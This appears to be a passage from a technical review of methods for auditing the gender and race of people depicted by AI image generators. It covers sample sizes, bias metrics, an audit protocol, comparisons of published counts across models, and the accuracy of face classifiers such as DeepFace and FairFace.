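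Discarding images that are hard to label can bias the count. Girrbach and colleagues removed every image that showed no people or people of different genders, which left 2,293,295 of about 3.2 million. The remaining images are easy to label, but if a model always drew one woman and one man for "two colleagues", all of its images for that prompt would disappear from the data.

### How many images are enough?

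For independent images, the usual 95% margin of error for a share p measured on n images is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

At a share of 50%, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points for 20 images and 9.8 for 100. Halving the margin takes four times as many images. The margin is wider when comparing two models, because both shares are uncertain. With 100 images from each model and shares near 50%, the margin on the difference is about 14 points.

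The margin-of-error formula fails when every image shows the same group. If all 20 engineers are men, it gives a margin of zero, but a model that draws women 14% of the time would still produce an all-male set of 20 about 5% of the time.

Auditors who run a model themselves can also fix the seed, the number that determines the starting noise. The same seed, prompt, model and settings should give the same picture, so another researcher can check the result. Gupta and Brown used the same 20 seeds throughout, which helps with comparisons, but a quirk of those seeds could affect many of their results.

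A more serious problem is that images from a few templates are not independent draws from everything people might type. Suppose a model's true shares of women for five wordings of "doctor" are 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%. The average is 50%, and if the auditor cares only about those five prompts, 100 images in all will estimate it to within about 10 points. But if the five stand in for all the ways of asking for a doctor, the sample size is five. The standard deviation of the five shares is 15.8 points, so the standard error of their average is 15.8 / √5 = 7.1. With only five wordings the multiplier is 2.78 instead of 1.96, so the margin is almost 20 points, even with a million images per wording.

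Adding wordings is therefore usually better than adding images. If other wordings vary as much as these five, 100 images give a margin of about 24 points when spread over five wordings and about 12 points when spread over 20.

To estimate the uncertainty in an average over their 92 occupations, Kolli and colleagues 1,000 times drew a new list of occupations at random from the original, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the average. Resampling individual images instead would have treated the original list as the only possible one and made the average look too precise.

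### What a product does to a prompt

People who type a prompt into a commercial product often don't know what text the image model receives. A language model may first expand the prompt, following hidden instructions called a system prompt. Llama 3, for example, expanded the prompts for AuraFlow's advertisements.

Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, tested the effect of these instructions on two image models that have a language model built in. Their bias score runs from 0, when all groups are equally common, to 1. Removing the default instructions lowered the average score from 0.902 to 0.890 for one model and from 0.876 to 0.867 for the other. Replacing them with instructions that the language model wrote for each prompt to avoid stereotypes lowered the scores to 0.844 and 0.790. Park and colleagues describe the influence of system prompts as strong, but removing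 the default ones changed the images only slightly. The replacements had a larger effect even though the part that draws the picture stayed the same, which shows that a company could change a product's results without retraining its image model.

Products may also do more than rewrite prompts. According to OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, thinking mode can search the web and generate several images from one prompt. If the system plans those images as a set, the plan may include varying the people, and four images from one request would then be poor evidence of what four separate requests would produce.

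Some requests produce no image. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes a policy check before the prompt reaches the image model and another on the finished picture. Dai and colleagues got no image for 21.2% of their requests to one Google model, mostly for prompts about race, religion and profession. Suppose 100 requests return 80 images, and 48 of them (60%) show men. An audit that reports only the 60% leaves out that the share could have been anywhere from 48%, if none of the missing images would have shown men, to 68%, if all of them would have.

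Running a model directly therefore shows what it produces from a known text, while testing a product built on it shows what a customer gets, at least on that date and with those account settings.

### Four ways to summarise the labels

*Group share* is the observed share of faces with a given label. It is the easiest of the four measures to interpret and the only one that shows which group is more common.

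*Normalised Shannon entropy* measures how evenly the faces are spread over the groups:

E = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p_K log p_K) / log K

Here K is the number of groups and each p is a group's share, with a share of zero adding nothing. E is 1 when all groups are equally common and 0 when only one appears. A 90/10 split between men and women gives 0.47, whichever group is larger. OpenAI calls E "skew", although a higher value means less skew. Kolli and colleagues subtract E from 1, so that a higher value means more concentration.

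Entropy also tends to come out too low in small samples. If a model draws women and men equally often and the auditor makes only two images, half the time both will show the same gender and the entropy will be 0. The average over many such pairs is 0.5, although the true value is 1. With 20 images, the shortfall is about 0.04 for two equally common groups and about 0.08 for seven.

*Frequency of heterogeneous outputs* is the proportion of prompts whose images show more than one group. OpenAI uses 20 images per prompt. *Imagen 3* (2024), Google's report on its model of that name, instead gives the percentage of prompts with homogeneous outputs. Both measures depend heavily on the number of images per prompt. If a model draws women 5% of the time for every prompt, 64% of prompts will count as heterogeneous with 20 images each, and 99% with 100. A single mislabelled face can also move a prompt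 from one category to the other.

*Total variation distance*, which Mucher and colleagues use, compares the measured shares with a reference distribution. It is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TVD = ½ × (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + … + |p_K − q_K|)

The p's are the measured shares and the q's are the reference shares. If the images are 70% White, 10% Black and 20% Asian, and the reference is 50%, 30% and 20%, the distance is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2 + 0) = 0.2. This means a fifth of the images would have to show someone from another group to match the reference. Chance raises this measure on average. A model that is equally likely to show either of two groups will still average a distance of about 0.09 from a 50/50 reference with 20 images, and 0.04 with 100.

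### Averaging per prompt or pooling everything

An auditor can calculate each measure for every prompt and average the results, or pool all the images and calculate it once. Here are three invented models, each with 20 images of nurses and 20 of engineers. The distances are measured from equal shares.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women among nurses | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
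| Women among engineers | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Pooled share of women | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Pooled entropy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average entropy per prompt | 0 | 0.29 | 1 |
| Heterogeneous prompts | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pooled distance | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average distance per prompt | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0 |

The pooled figures make a model that draws only female nurses and male engineers look perfectly balanced. The frequency of heterogeneous outputs has a different weakness, because two images are enough to give Model B the same score as Model C.

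If every prompt contributes the same number of faces, the average share is the same whether we pool all the faces or average over prompts, but entropy and distance are not. In OpenAI's addendum, for example, 79% of the individuals drawn by GPT-4o are men, which would give a pooled entropy of about 0.74. OpenAI reports 0.27, which makes sense if that figure is an average over prompts and the women are concentrated in some of them.

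Results from the two methods can move in opposite directions. When Kolli and colleagues put people in settings unrelated to their jobs, pooled concentration across all the visual details rose from 0.452 to 0.499, but the average for each job fell from 0.724 to 0.694. They attribute this to unrelated settings pulling different jobs towards a shared default, which makes the jobs look more alike without making the pictures of any single job more uniform.

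### A protocol for one model

1. Decide whether to test the bare model or a product. Write down the version, settings and date. For a product, use a new account with no personalisation, and save the rewritten prompt if the product shows it.
2. Choose the attribute, the reference distribution and the largest acceptable gap before making any images. Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, found that audits commonly measure the distance from an ideal without setting a rule for what would pass. The rule also determines the sample size: a gap of five points means little until the margin is smaller than that, which takes at least 385 independent images at a share of 50%.
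3. Draw at least 20 jobs at random from an official list, and leave out gendered titles such as "waitress". Don't pick jobs because they are likely to be skewed.
4. Write 20 wordings for each job, half asking for a portrait and half for a natural scene. Ask for one person each time, and test groups separately. Have two people who don't know the purpose of the audit check the prompts for hints about gender or race.
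5. Make five images per wording, each from a separate request and with a recorded seed where possible. This gives 100 images per job and 2,000 in all. Add more wordings if the margin is still wider than the gap chosen in step 2.
6. Record every refusal, blocked image and picture without a visible face, and don't replace them with new attempts. Report the highest and lowest shares that the missing images would allow.
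7. Label the faces with the classifier, and have at least two people label a random sample of the same images without seeing its answers.
8. Calculate the share, entropy and total variation distance for each job, using all 100 images, and then average over jobs. Report the pooled figures separately, and compare portraits with scenes.
9. To get a margin for the average, resample the jobs with repeats allowed, then resample the wordings within each chosen job. Recalculate the result 1,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95%.
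10. Publish the prompts, seeds, images and labels, and run the same prompts again whenever the company changes the model or the product.

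## What have face counts of generated images found?

The early audits of image generators mostly used prompts for pictures of people at work, and developers have since replaced the models they tested. Gupta and Brown describe two of these audits, both published in 2023. Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues gave occupations to DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion and got pictures that matched old stereotypes rather than the current workforce. Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues tested 150 occupations in Stable Diffusion and other models and got pictures of mostly men and White people. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* reports that Ghosh and Caliskan, also in 2023, left out the occupation and found that Stable Diffusion's pictures of "a person" most resembled light-skinned Western men.

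Later counts cover newer models, more prompt wordings and a second language. Their findings conflict, and those for DALL-E 3 differ on both gender and race.

### OpenAI's own count

OpenAI published a count when it released GPT-4o's image generator in March 2025. It ran prompts such as "a happy person" and "a doctor" 20 times each, did the same with prompts for groups, and compared the results with those of its older model, DALL-E 3.

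| Prompts | Model | Men | Women | White | Black | East Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | DALL-E 3 | 86% | 14% | 90% | 0% | 7% |
| Individuals | GPT-4o | 79% | 21% | 67% | 19% | 2% |
| Groups | DALL-E 3 | 61% | 35% | 81% | 3% | 13% |
| Groups | GPT-4o | 56% | 44% | 64% | 21% | 4% |

OpenAI concludes that GPT-4o is less biased than DALL-E 3 on all its metrics. Most of the change in race is the rise in Black people's share of individuals, from 0% to 19%. The share of East Asian people fell, and Southeast Asian people are at 0% in all four rows. The share of light-skinned individuals fell from 90% to 59%, a larger drop than in the White share. Most of GPT-4o's other individuals had medium skin. OpenAI classed 12% of all GPT-4o's individuals as dark-skinned and none as very dark.

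OpenAI calls the evaluation automated but doesn't name the classifier alongside these figures. The evaluation's seven race labels match those of FairFace, a collection of labelled face photographs that many researchers use to train classifiers, so OpenAI may have used a classifier trained on FairFace.

The shares alone don't show whether GPT-4o varies the person when someone repeats a request. For that, the entropy figures are more useful. The table below compares the entropy OpenAI reports with the entropy of its published shares, treating all the pictures as one pool:

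| Prompts and attribute | Pooled entropy | Reported entropy | Prompts with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3, individuals, gender | 0.58 | 0.17 | 35% |
| GPT-4o, individuals, gender | 0.74 | 0.27 | 46% |
| GPT-4o, individuals, race | 0.53 | 0.36 | 85% |
| GPT-4o, groups, gender | 0.99 | 0.95 | 100% |
| GPT-4o, groups, race | 0.55 | 0.50 | 100% |

An invented set of 100 prompts can produce a gap like the one for gender among GPT-4o's individuals. For 45 of the prompts, all 20 pictures show men, and for 9 they all show women. Another 38 give 17 men and 3 women, and the last 8 give 3 men and 17 women. Altogether, 78.5% of the people are men, 46% of the prompts give mixed results, and the average entropy is 0.28, which is very close to what OpenAI found. Other combinations would fit too, but in any case 54% of OpenAI's prompts for individuals returned a single gender in all 20 pictures.

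For race, the reported entropy is about two thirds of the pooled figure, compared with about a third for gender. So with GPT-4o, the prompt largely determines the person's gender, while race varies more between pictures from the same prompt, such as pictures of a doctor. Part of the difference in mixed results arises because race has seven labels and gender has two, which makes at least one picture in 20 more likely to get a different label.

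The perfect scores for groups are weak evidence of gender balance, because twenty pictures of three construction workers contain 60 people, and one woman among them is enough for the prompt to count as mixed.

### What developers publish now

In the same document, OpenAI said it would use entropy and the frequency of mixed results as key metrics of progress, but neither figure appears in its system cards for the later ChatGPT Images 2.0 and 2.5. Both cards cover tests for pictures that break OpenAI's rules, which a model could pass even if it drew every doctor as a White man. For version 2.0, OpenAI used prompts designed to produce forbidden images, and its automated grader found that 685 of 3,112 pictures broke the rules. For version 2.5, OpenAI breaks down similar results by category, including sexual content, violence and hate.

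Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026) are similar. They mainly report how human raters ranked the models' pictures, and neither contains a count by gender or race. Both refer readers to the card of the underlying language model for more on ethics and safety. On its product page for Gemini 3 Pro Image, Google DeepMind says it evaluates "representation" but gives no results. Google's 2024 report on Imagen 3 did include such figures.

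Companies may still be counting faces privately, but outsiders who want to know the apparent gender and race of the people a recent commercial model depicts have to generate images and count for themselves. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* did this in January 2026 for OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, the successor to GPT-4o's generator, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. It ran four prompts that mentioned no occupation 400 times each on both models and labelled the faces with DeepFace.

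| Prompt | Men, GPT Image 1.5 | Men, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |
| All four | 70.6% | 6.3% |

The two models default to opposite genders, but DeepFace labelled nearly all the people in both models' images White (96.9% for the OpenAI model and 95.9% for the Google model). It labelled none of the 1,600 people in the Google model's images Black or Asian.

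The study also measured skin colour from the pixels of each face. The Google model's faces were darker on average, although nearly the same share of each model's faces was labelled White. Blusher may explain some of the difference, since it changes the measured colour and the study reports it on many of the women.

The difference between this 96.9% and the 67% that OpenAI reported for GPT-4o doesn't show that the newer model is less diverse, because OpenAI's prompts included occupations and its classifier may also have been different.

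### Four generations of Stable Diffusion

Gupta and Brown's comparison over time, published in September 2026, is fairer because they gave every model the same prompts. DeepFace labelled 76.4% of their 8,000 pictures male. In US employment statistics, the average share of women across their 20 jobs is about 50%, so the choice of jobs doesn't explain the surplus of men.

| Model | Men | Average distance from 50% | White |
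|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0% | 28.9 points | 56.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3% | 31.5 points | 57.1% |
| SDXL | 81.0% | 32.5 points | 60.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1% | 29.1 points | 62.0% |

The distance is the gap between the share of men in a job and an even split, averaged over the 20 jobs. SDXL, the third generation, is the worst on both measures. Gupta and Brown stress that it is also one of the most widely used, so people who stay with it don't benefit from the improvement in its successor.

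Stable Diffusion 3 Medium generates the most women of the four models, but on average its jobs are no closer to an even gender split than version 1.5's. Most of its women are in historically female jobs, where the share of men fell to 45.2%, from 65.5% in SDXL. In historically male jobs, about 95% of the people it generates are still men. The share of men among pilots rose to 98%, from between 80% and 88% in the earlier models.

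Men are the majority even in images of historically female jobs, at 57.6% across all four models. Women are 82% of American social workers but 22% of those in images from version 2.1. For teachers, the figures are 74% and 17%.

There is some reason to doubt the labels behind this result. DeepFace classed between 35% and 42% of the nurses as men, depending on the model, whereas Kolli and colleagues found about 99% women among generated nurses. The two teams used different prompts, but the gap is very large. Gupta and Brown had also switched off the setting that makes DeepFace reject a picture when it finds no face. With the setting off, DeepFace analyses the whole picture and still returns a gender. They reported a detected face in every picture, but DeepFace may have labelled some pictures without finding a face, and they checked only 50 by eye.

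This hardly matters for the most lopsided jobs. At least 97% of programmers are men in the images from all four models, and ordinary errors would be unlikely to produce that figure from a balanced set of pictures.

Gupta and Brown also tried GPT-image-1, the version of GPT-4o's image generator that OpenAI offers to developers. They made 20 pictures for each of five jobs with a single wording:

| Job | Men, four Stable Diffusion models | Men, GPT-image-1 |
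|---|---|---|
| Programmer | 97–100% | 80% |
| Construction worker | 97–100% | 100% |
| Firefighter | 94–100% | 70% |
| Cleaner | 80–92% | 65% |
| Nurse | 35–42% | 35% |

The reported overall share of men is 68.5%, which is impossible with 100 pictures because it isn't a whole number of pictures. The reported figures for the five jobs average 70%. For Stable Diffusion, the average for the same jobs is about 84%.

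The comparison favours GPT-image-1. Gupta and Brown say they picked the jobs in which the Stable Diffusion models were most stereotyped, although nurse is an odd fit for that description. Almost any other model will look better on jobs chosen this way. Gupta and Brown call the comparison exploratory.

### English and German prompts

Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026), in *BAFIS*, tested whether the language of a prompt affects the results. They used prompts for 151 occupations and generated four images per prompt with each of five models, 21,140 in all. The program YOLOv8 found the faces, and a FairFace classifier labelled them.

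Midjourney, Playground and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium drew more than 55% men in both languages. DALL-E 3 drew about equal numbers, and FLUX.1-dev drew more women than men. The results for race varied even more:

| Model | White, English prompts | White, German prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 43.0% | 46.3% |
| Midjourney v6.1 | 69.7% | 81.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 67.7% | 96.7% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 86.8% | 93.8% |
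| Playground v2.5 | 91.5% | 88.2% |

The share of faces counted as White in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's images rose by 29 percentage points when the prompts were in German. The model may link the prompt's language to where the person lives. If so, the results of an English-only audit would differ greatly from what German customers get.

Klassert and colleagues conclude that gender bias is mostly lower in German. In construction and maintenance jobs, for example, men make up 86% of the faces for English prompts and 70% for German ones. But German job titles have male and female forms, such as *Buchhalter* and *Buchhalterin* for an accountant, and a quarter of the German prompts use the female form, which specifies a woman instead of leaving the gender open.

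If the 70% includes those prompts, and they produced a quarter of the faces, all women, then the other German prompts produced about 94% men, more than the English ones did. Those prompts probably produced less than a quarter of the faces, since the group prompts put several faces in each picture, but including them could still account for much of the apparent improvement. With the ordinary masculine form, which German speakers also use for people in general, Playground and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium drew more than 80% men.

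### Why do the counts of DALL-E 3 disagree?

OpenAI found that 86% of the people in DALL-E 3's images were men and 90% were White. Klassert and colleagues found about as many women as men, and with English prompts, 43% of the people were White. In Aghazadeh and Kovashka's advertisements, 75% of the people were men and 60% were White.

The balance in BAFIS does not come only from pooling female nurses with male engineers. Klassert and colleagues report a mean absolute deviation of 0.195 for gender, where 0 is an even split and 0.5 is a single gender. They say no model matched their baseline for random results. If they calculated the deviation prompt by prompt, that baseline is too strict for sets of four pictures, because a perfectly balanced model would still often draw three men and one woman, or four men, and its average deviation would be 0.19. By that standard, DALL-E 3 is about as balanced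 as this test can show. In OpenAI's test, it returned a single gender for 65% of the prompts for individuals.

Classifier error is unlikely to be the main reason, because FairFace would have had to label about 42% of the men as female to turn 86% men into an even split. Visitors to the BAFIS website also compared sets of pictures from two models and voted on which was less biased. These votes don't depend on FairFace, and DALL-E 3 came first overall, though there were only 459 comparisons and Midjourney was slightly ahead in English.

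The group prompts in BAFIS don't explain the difference either, because OpenAI found that 81% of the people were White even in DALL-E 3's images of groups. The mix of occupations may explain some of the gap in gender, but it is much harder to see how it could explain the gap in race. FairFace labelled 23% of DALL-E 3's faces Indian for the English prompts in BAFIS, while OpenAI found 0%.

The most likely cause is prompt rewriting. Klassert and colleagues note that DALL-E 3 automatically makes prompts more detailed and translates German ones into English. If the rewriting step turns "a photo of the face of an accountant" into a description of an Indian woman with glasses, the image model draws an Indian woman because the prompt specifies one. In OpenAI's tests, a chat model called DALL-E 3 as a tool, so a different rewriter with different instructions may have written the prompts.

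This would also explain why DALL-E 3's share of White faces hardly changed between English and German, since the image model got English text both times. This is an inference, because Klassert and colleagues don't discuss OpenAI's figures. Someone could easily test it by saving the rewritten prompts and counting how many mention gender or race. If most do, both counts could be right, but they would reflect the prompt rewriting as well as the image model.

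### Which findings recur?

Several of these studies share a labelling tool, so they are less independent than they seem. Gupta and Brown, Aghazadeh and Kovashka, and *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* all used DeepFace. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *BiasIG*, tested eight open models and labelled the people in the images with InternVL, a model that answers questions about pictures. They first trained InternVL further on FairFace, a collection of photographs also used to train the classifier in BAFIS.

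The most consistent finding is that White is the most common race label. This is true of counts made with DeepFace and FairFace, of OpenAI's count, and even of DALL-E 3 in BAFIS, where White people were less than half of the total. Luo and colleagues found that at least 79% of the people in images of "an attractive person" were White for each of the five models they give figures for. Mucher and colleagues also found White people overrepresented, most of all in Google's Imagen 4 Fast.

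The size of the White majority is much less certain, but the one direct comparison between tools is encouraging. In images generated by Stable Diffusion 3 Medium from English job prompts, DeepFace classified 62.0% of faces as White and FairFace 67.7%. Some difference is expected because DeepFace has separate labels for Latino and Middle Eastern people and BAFIS doesn't.

Different image generators also show mainly men in technical and manual jobs. In BAFIS, men are 74% of the faces for technical and engineering jobs with English prompts, while Gupta and Brown found at least 96% men among engineers. The percentages differ partly because they come from different models.

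The evidence that generators draw more men than women is less consistent. Most counts that use job titles show more men, but FLUX.1-dev and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image both draw more women. Results also vary with the prompt. SDXL drew 81% men for Gupta and Brown's jobs but 69% women for Luo and colleagues' "an attractive person".

Only Gupta and Brown found a male majority in historically female jobs. In BAFIS, women are 72% of the faces in healthcare and social services with English prompts. The two studies also disagree about whether models exaggerate the gender imbalance in the real workforce. Gupta and Brown found women underrepresented by 20 to 31 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Klassert and colleagues found no exaggeration relative to German statistics, but their comparison used German prompts, apparently including the explicitly female ones.

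The finding that SDXL is the most skewed generation also comes only from Gupta and Brown. Luo and colleagues gave SDXL the best score of their eight models for underspecified prompts, at 89.3 out of 100, ahead of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at 86.6. Their score covers race and age as well as gender, and personal traits and relationships as well as jobs, so both rankings could be correct.

Their scoring formula is also very forgiving. It takes the cosine similarity between the measured shares and the reference shares, which is 1 when the proportions match exactly, then adds 1 and halves the result:

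S = ½ × (1 + cosine similarity)

A model that drew only men would still score 85 out of 100 against a reference of half women and half men, and SDXL, which drew 81% men in Gupta and Brown's test, would score 92. A model that drew only White people would score 75 against a reference of four equally common races. The formula gives lower scores for race than for gender even when a model is equally extreme on both. Luo and colleagues conclude that newer models are fairly balanced on gender and much less so on race, but part of that difference comes from the formula.

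## How reliable are the labels, and what would a correct label be?

The correct label for a face's gender or race could be how the person identifies or how viewers perceive them, and the two can differ. People in photographs can say how they identify, but a generated face has no real person to ask, so researchers can only measure how viewers perceive it. For this reason, *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (Wei, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) describes the faces in its audit of eight image generators as "male-coded" and "female-coded".

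Published accuracy figures are based on different definitions of a correct label. Some tests compare the software's labels with how the people pictured described themselves, some with what human viewers saw in the picture, and some with the prompt used to generate it. The same program can get quite different scores under each definition.

### Objections to the categories

In *The Misgendering Machines* (2018), Os Keyes reviewed research on automatic gender recognition and found that nearly all of it treated gender as binary, and most of it assumed that gender is fixed and that software can read it from the body. Software built on those assumptions will misclassify some trans people and will always misclassify people who are neither men nor women. In *How Computers See Gender* (2019), Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker tested commercial services on 2,450 Instagram photographs whose owners had tagged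 their gender. The services correctly labelled about 98% of the people tagged simply as women or men, but mislabelled trans men up to 38% of the time. They mislabelled every non-binary person because they could only label people as women or men.

A similar objection applies to race labels. Mucher and colleagues point out that race has no scientific definition and that people in different places draw the lines differently, so a face that counts as White in one country may not in another. They also acknowledge that "Hispanic", one of their own labels, refers to linguistic origin, and that people of any appearance can be Hispanic.

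The usual reply is that discrimination often acts on appearance. A landlord can turn away an applicant at the door because she looks Black, without knowing her ancestry. In the experiment with lumber-industry job advertisements, Facebook's choice of audience changed with the apparent race of the man in the picture, whatever race he would have reported on a census form. Anyone studying whom an audience sees therefore has good reason to measure appearance.

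This reply is stronger for generated faces, since a wrong label misgenders nobody. But it doesn't answer all of Keyes's criticism, because with only two labels, a generator that sometimes draws androgynous people can get the same score as one that never does. In *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave their human annotators a separate category for people who fitted neither label, but none of the seven programs they tested had one.

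In a count of apparent gender or race, the correct label for a face is the one that careful human viewers would agree on. This definition doesn't work for faces they disagree about.

### Errors on photographs of real people

The best-known test of gender classifiers is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran software from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from African and European countries. The three programs misclassified at most 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men, but up to 34.7% of the darker-skinned women.

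An and Kwak used Face++ to count the people in brands' social media pictures, so some of those they counted as Black men may have been Black women. Face++ labelled 90% of the test faces correctly overall, close to the figure An and Kwak relied on, but it labelled 34.5% of the darker-skinned women male and almost never labelled darker-skinned men female. How many people were miscounted depends on when An and Kwak ran the software, because a retest that Raji and Buolamwini published in 2019 found that Face++'s error rate for darker-skinned women had dropped to 4.1%.

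Most photograph collections used to train classifiers were heavily White. Kärkkäinen and Joo published FairFace in 2021 to correct this, with 108,501 photographs spread fairly evenly over seven racial groups. Crowd workers labeled the photographs, so a classifier trained on FairFace learns to predict the race that viewers perceive, which is what a count of apparent race is meant to measure.

Wei and colleagues compared three programs on the Chicago Face Database, a set of studio portraits whose subjects reported their own race. They then ran the same programs on 40,000 generated faces, treating the gender and race named in each prompt as the correct label.

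| Faces | Attribute | FairFace | DeepFace | InsightFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 739 photographs | Gender | 97.0% | 81.5% | 86.7% |
| 739 photographs | Race, five groups | 86.6% | 70.0% | – |
| 739 photographs | Race, four groups | 90.0% | 79.7% | – |
| 40,000 generated | Gender | 99.2% | 81.3% | 77.5% |
| 40,000 generated | Race, five groups | 78.9% | 75.8% | – |
| 40,000 generated | Race, four groups | 87.9% | 80.2% | – |

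DeepFace's 81.5% accuracy for gender is poor, since random guessing would get about half of the faces right and these are clear, front-facing portraits. Its accuracy is probably lower on advertisements, which also show people side-on, in hats or half in shadow. Several audits of image generators used DeepFace.

Merging Indian and Latino people into one group, which leaves four groups, raises the scores because the software often confused the two and those mistakes no longer count as errors. The generated set had equal numbers of faces from five groups, so Indian and Latino faces made up 40% of it. The merger raises FairFace's score by nine percentage points, which means it had swapped the labels on about 22% of those faces.

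### Errors on generated faces

Audits of generators usually rely on underspecified prompts, so the most relevant test does the same. Lyu and colleagues made 6,000 pictures with three open models, using prompts such as "a photo of one real person who is a lawyer". Two annotators labelled every picture independently, with a kappa of 0.86, and then discussed the ones they disagreed on. The team ran seven programs on the same pictures, including these five:

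| Program | Men labelled correctly | Women labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 97.5% | 90.2% |
| BLIP-2 | 98.8% | 88.3% |
| FairFace | 98.7% | 88.3% |
| MiVOLO | 98.8% | 81.4% |
| Face++ | 98.1% | 77.1% |

CLIP scores how well a caption fits a picture, so it can classify a face by comparing the scores for a caption describing a man and one describing a woman. BLIP-2 answers questions about pictures, and MiVOLO is a dedicated gender classifier. Face++ returned no labels for pictures from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, so its figures cover only the other two image generators.

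All five programs label nearly every man correctly but do noticeably worse on women. Face++ mislabels almost a quarter of the women as men, even though its overall accuracy is 91.6%.

Another recent test gave much better results. Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, asked two image models for groups such as "a group of three Black women", so that the prompt supplied a right answer for every face. They cropped out 1,832 faces and ran three programs on them:

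| Program | Race correct | No usable race label | Gender correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 95.7% | 2.5% | 99.7% |
| CLIP | 95.3% | 0% | 99.9% |
| DeepFace | 87.7% | 7.5% | 92.7% |

These scores may well be too high. An image generator given the prompt "three Black women" may exaggerate whatever it associates with those words, such as long hair or make-up, and produce faces that are easier to label than those it produces for "three mechanics". FairFace's results fit this explanation. It recognised 88.3% of the women in the pictures from Lyu and colleagues, whose prompts mentioned no gender, but at least 97% of the women in a test by Wei and colleagues, whose prompts did. The generators also differed, so the prompts may not account for the whole gap.

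Sambandham and Schön also kept only the pictures in which a face detector found exactly the number of faces they had requested. This removed many pictures with hidden or distorted faces, which an ordinary audit has to deal with.

The race test had only four groups: White, Black, Asian and Indian. No prompt asked for Latino or Middle Eastern people, because classifiers often confuse them with other groups, and a label such as "Latino" or "Middle Eastern" counted as unusable. *Embedding Arithmetic* (Sambandham and Schön, 2026) included both groups in an earlier test on portraits from one image model. CLIP's accuracy on race in that test was 84.8%, about ten points lower than in the four-group test. FairFace scored 92.8%, and it often labelled Hispanic and Middle Eastern faces Indian. A real audit can't leave these people out, because the generator may draw them even if the auditor has no reliable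 label for them.

Both tests report race accuracy as an average over all groups, so either average could hide low accuracy for one group, as the 90% figure for Face++ did.

Using the prompt as the correct label can understate a classifier's accuracy. If someone asks for a White woman and the image generator draws a person whom most viewers take for Latina, a classifier that agrees with the viewers is scored as wrong. Wei and colleagues showed generated faces to 19 people, whose labels matched the prompt for 97% of the Black faces, 96% of the Asian faces and 89% of the White ones. In a separate test with emotional expressions, FairFace's labels matched the prompt for only 70% to 80% of the faces prompted as White. People probably wouldn't have called some of the mismatched faces White either.

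### The effect of a smile

A person's expression can change the gender label. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026), by Doh, Gulati and colleagues, tested three programs on generated women and men with attributes such as "happy" and "unhappy". These are the results for women drawn by Stable Diffusion 2.1:

| Program | Happy women labelled correctly | Unhappy women labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
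| InsightFace | 84.8% | 28.5% |
| DeepFace | 68.7% | 11.3% |

DeepFace misclassified nearly nine in ten of the unhappy women as men, while it classified at least 98.5% of the men correctly, whatever their attributes. FairFace was also least accurate on unhappy women, but it still classified 91.3% of them correctly.

This may help explain why Gupta and Brown, who also used DeepFace, counted 35% to 42% of their generated nurses as men. If DeepFace recognised about two thirds of the women as women, as it did with the happy women here, it would label about a third of an all-female set of nurses as men.

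Their own check doesn't rule this out. One of them looked at 50 pictures and agreed with DeepFace on 48, which is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 86% to over 99%. Only about a dozen of the 50 would have had a female label, so the check is weak evidence of DeepFace's accuracy on women.

Wei and colleagues cite *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* among their reasons for choosing FairFace. The two papers share two authors, but FairFace also beat DeepFace in both tests by Sambandham and Schön, who are independent of both teams. FairFace is the better choice for an auditor deciding between the two programs.

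### When people disagree

Mucher and colleagues checked their race labels on 300 generated portraits. The prompts named a job, a place or a surname but no race, so the faces were closer to what an ordinary audit produces. Two members of the team and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that can read images, each labelled every picture as White, Black, Asian, Hispanic or other. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.786 between the two people and averaged 0.715 between them and Gemini.

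Gemini therefore did nearly as well as a second human. But the two people's agreement was itself fairly low, even though both belonged to the team and had presumably discussed what the labels meant. In the test on 1,832 faces, the three programs agreed with one another more closely than these two people did, with kappas between 0.85 and 1.00. This is probably because prompts that name a race produce faces that are easier to agree on, not because software perceives race more consistently than people do.

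The Hispanic label was much worse, with a kappa of 0.463 across the two people and Gemini. To see what that means, suppose each labeller calls 10% of the faces Hispanic. When one of them uses the label, another will agree only about 52% of the time:

0.10 + 0.463 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.52

In 59% of the disagreements over the Hispanic label, the other label was White, and in 33% it was Asian. Gemini tended to label people Hispanic when the human labellers chose White, so a count based on Gemini would show more Hispanic people than a human count of the same pictures. The two human labellers also often disagreed with each other about who was Hispanic.

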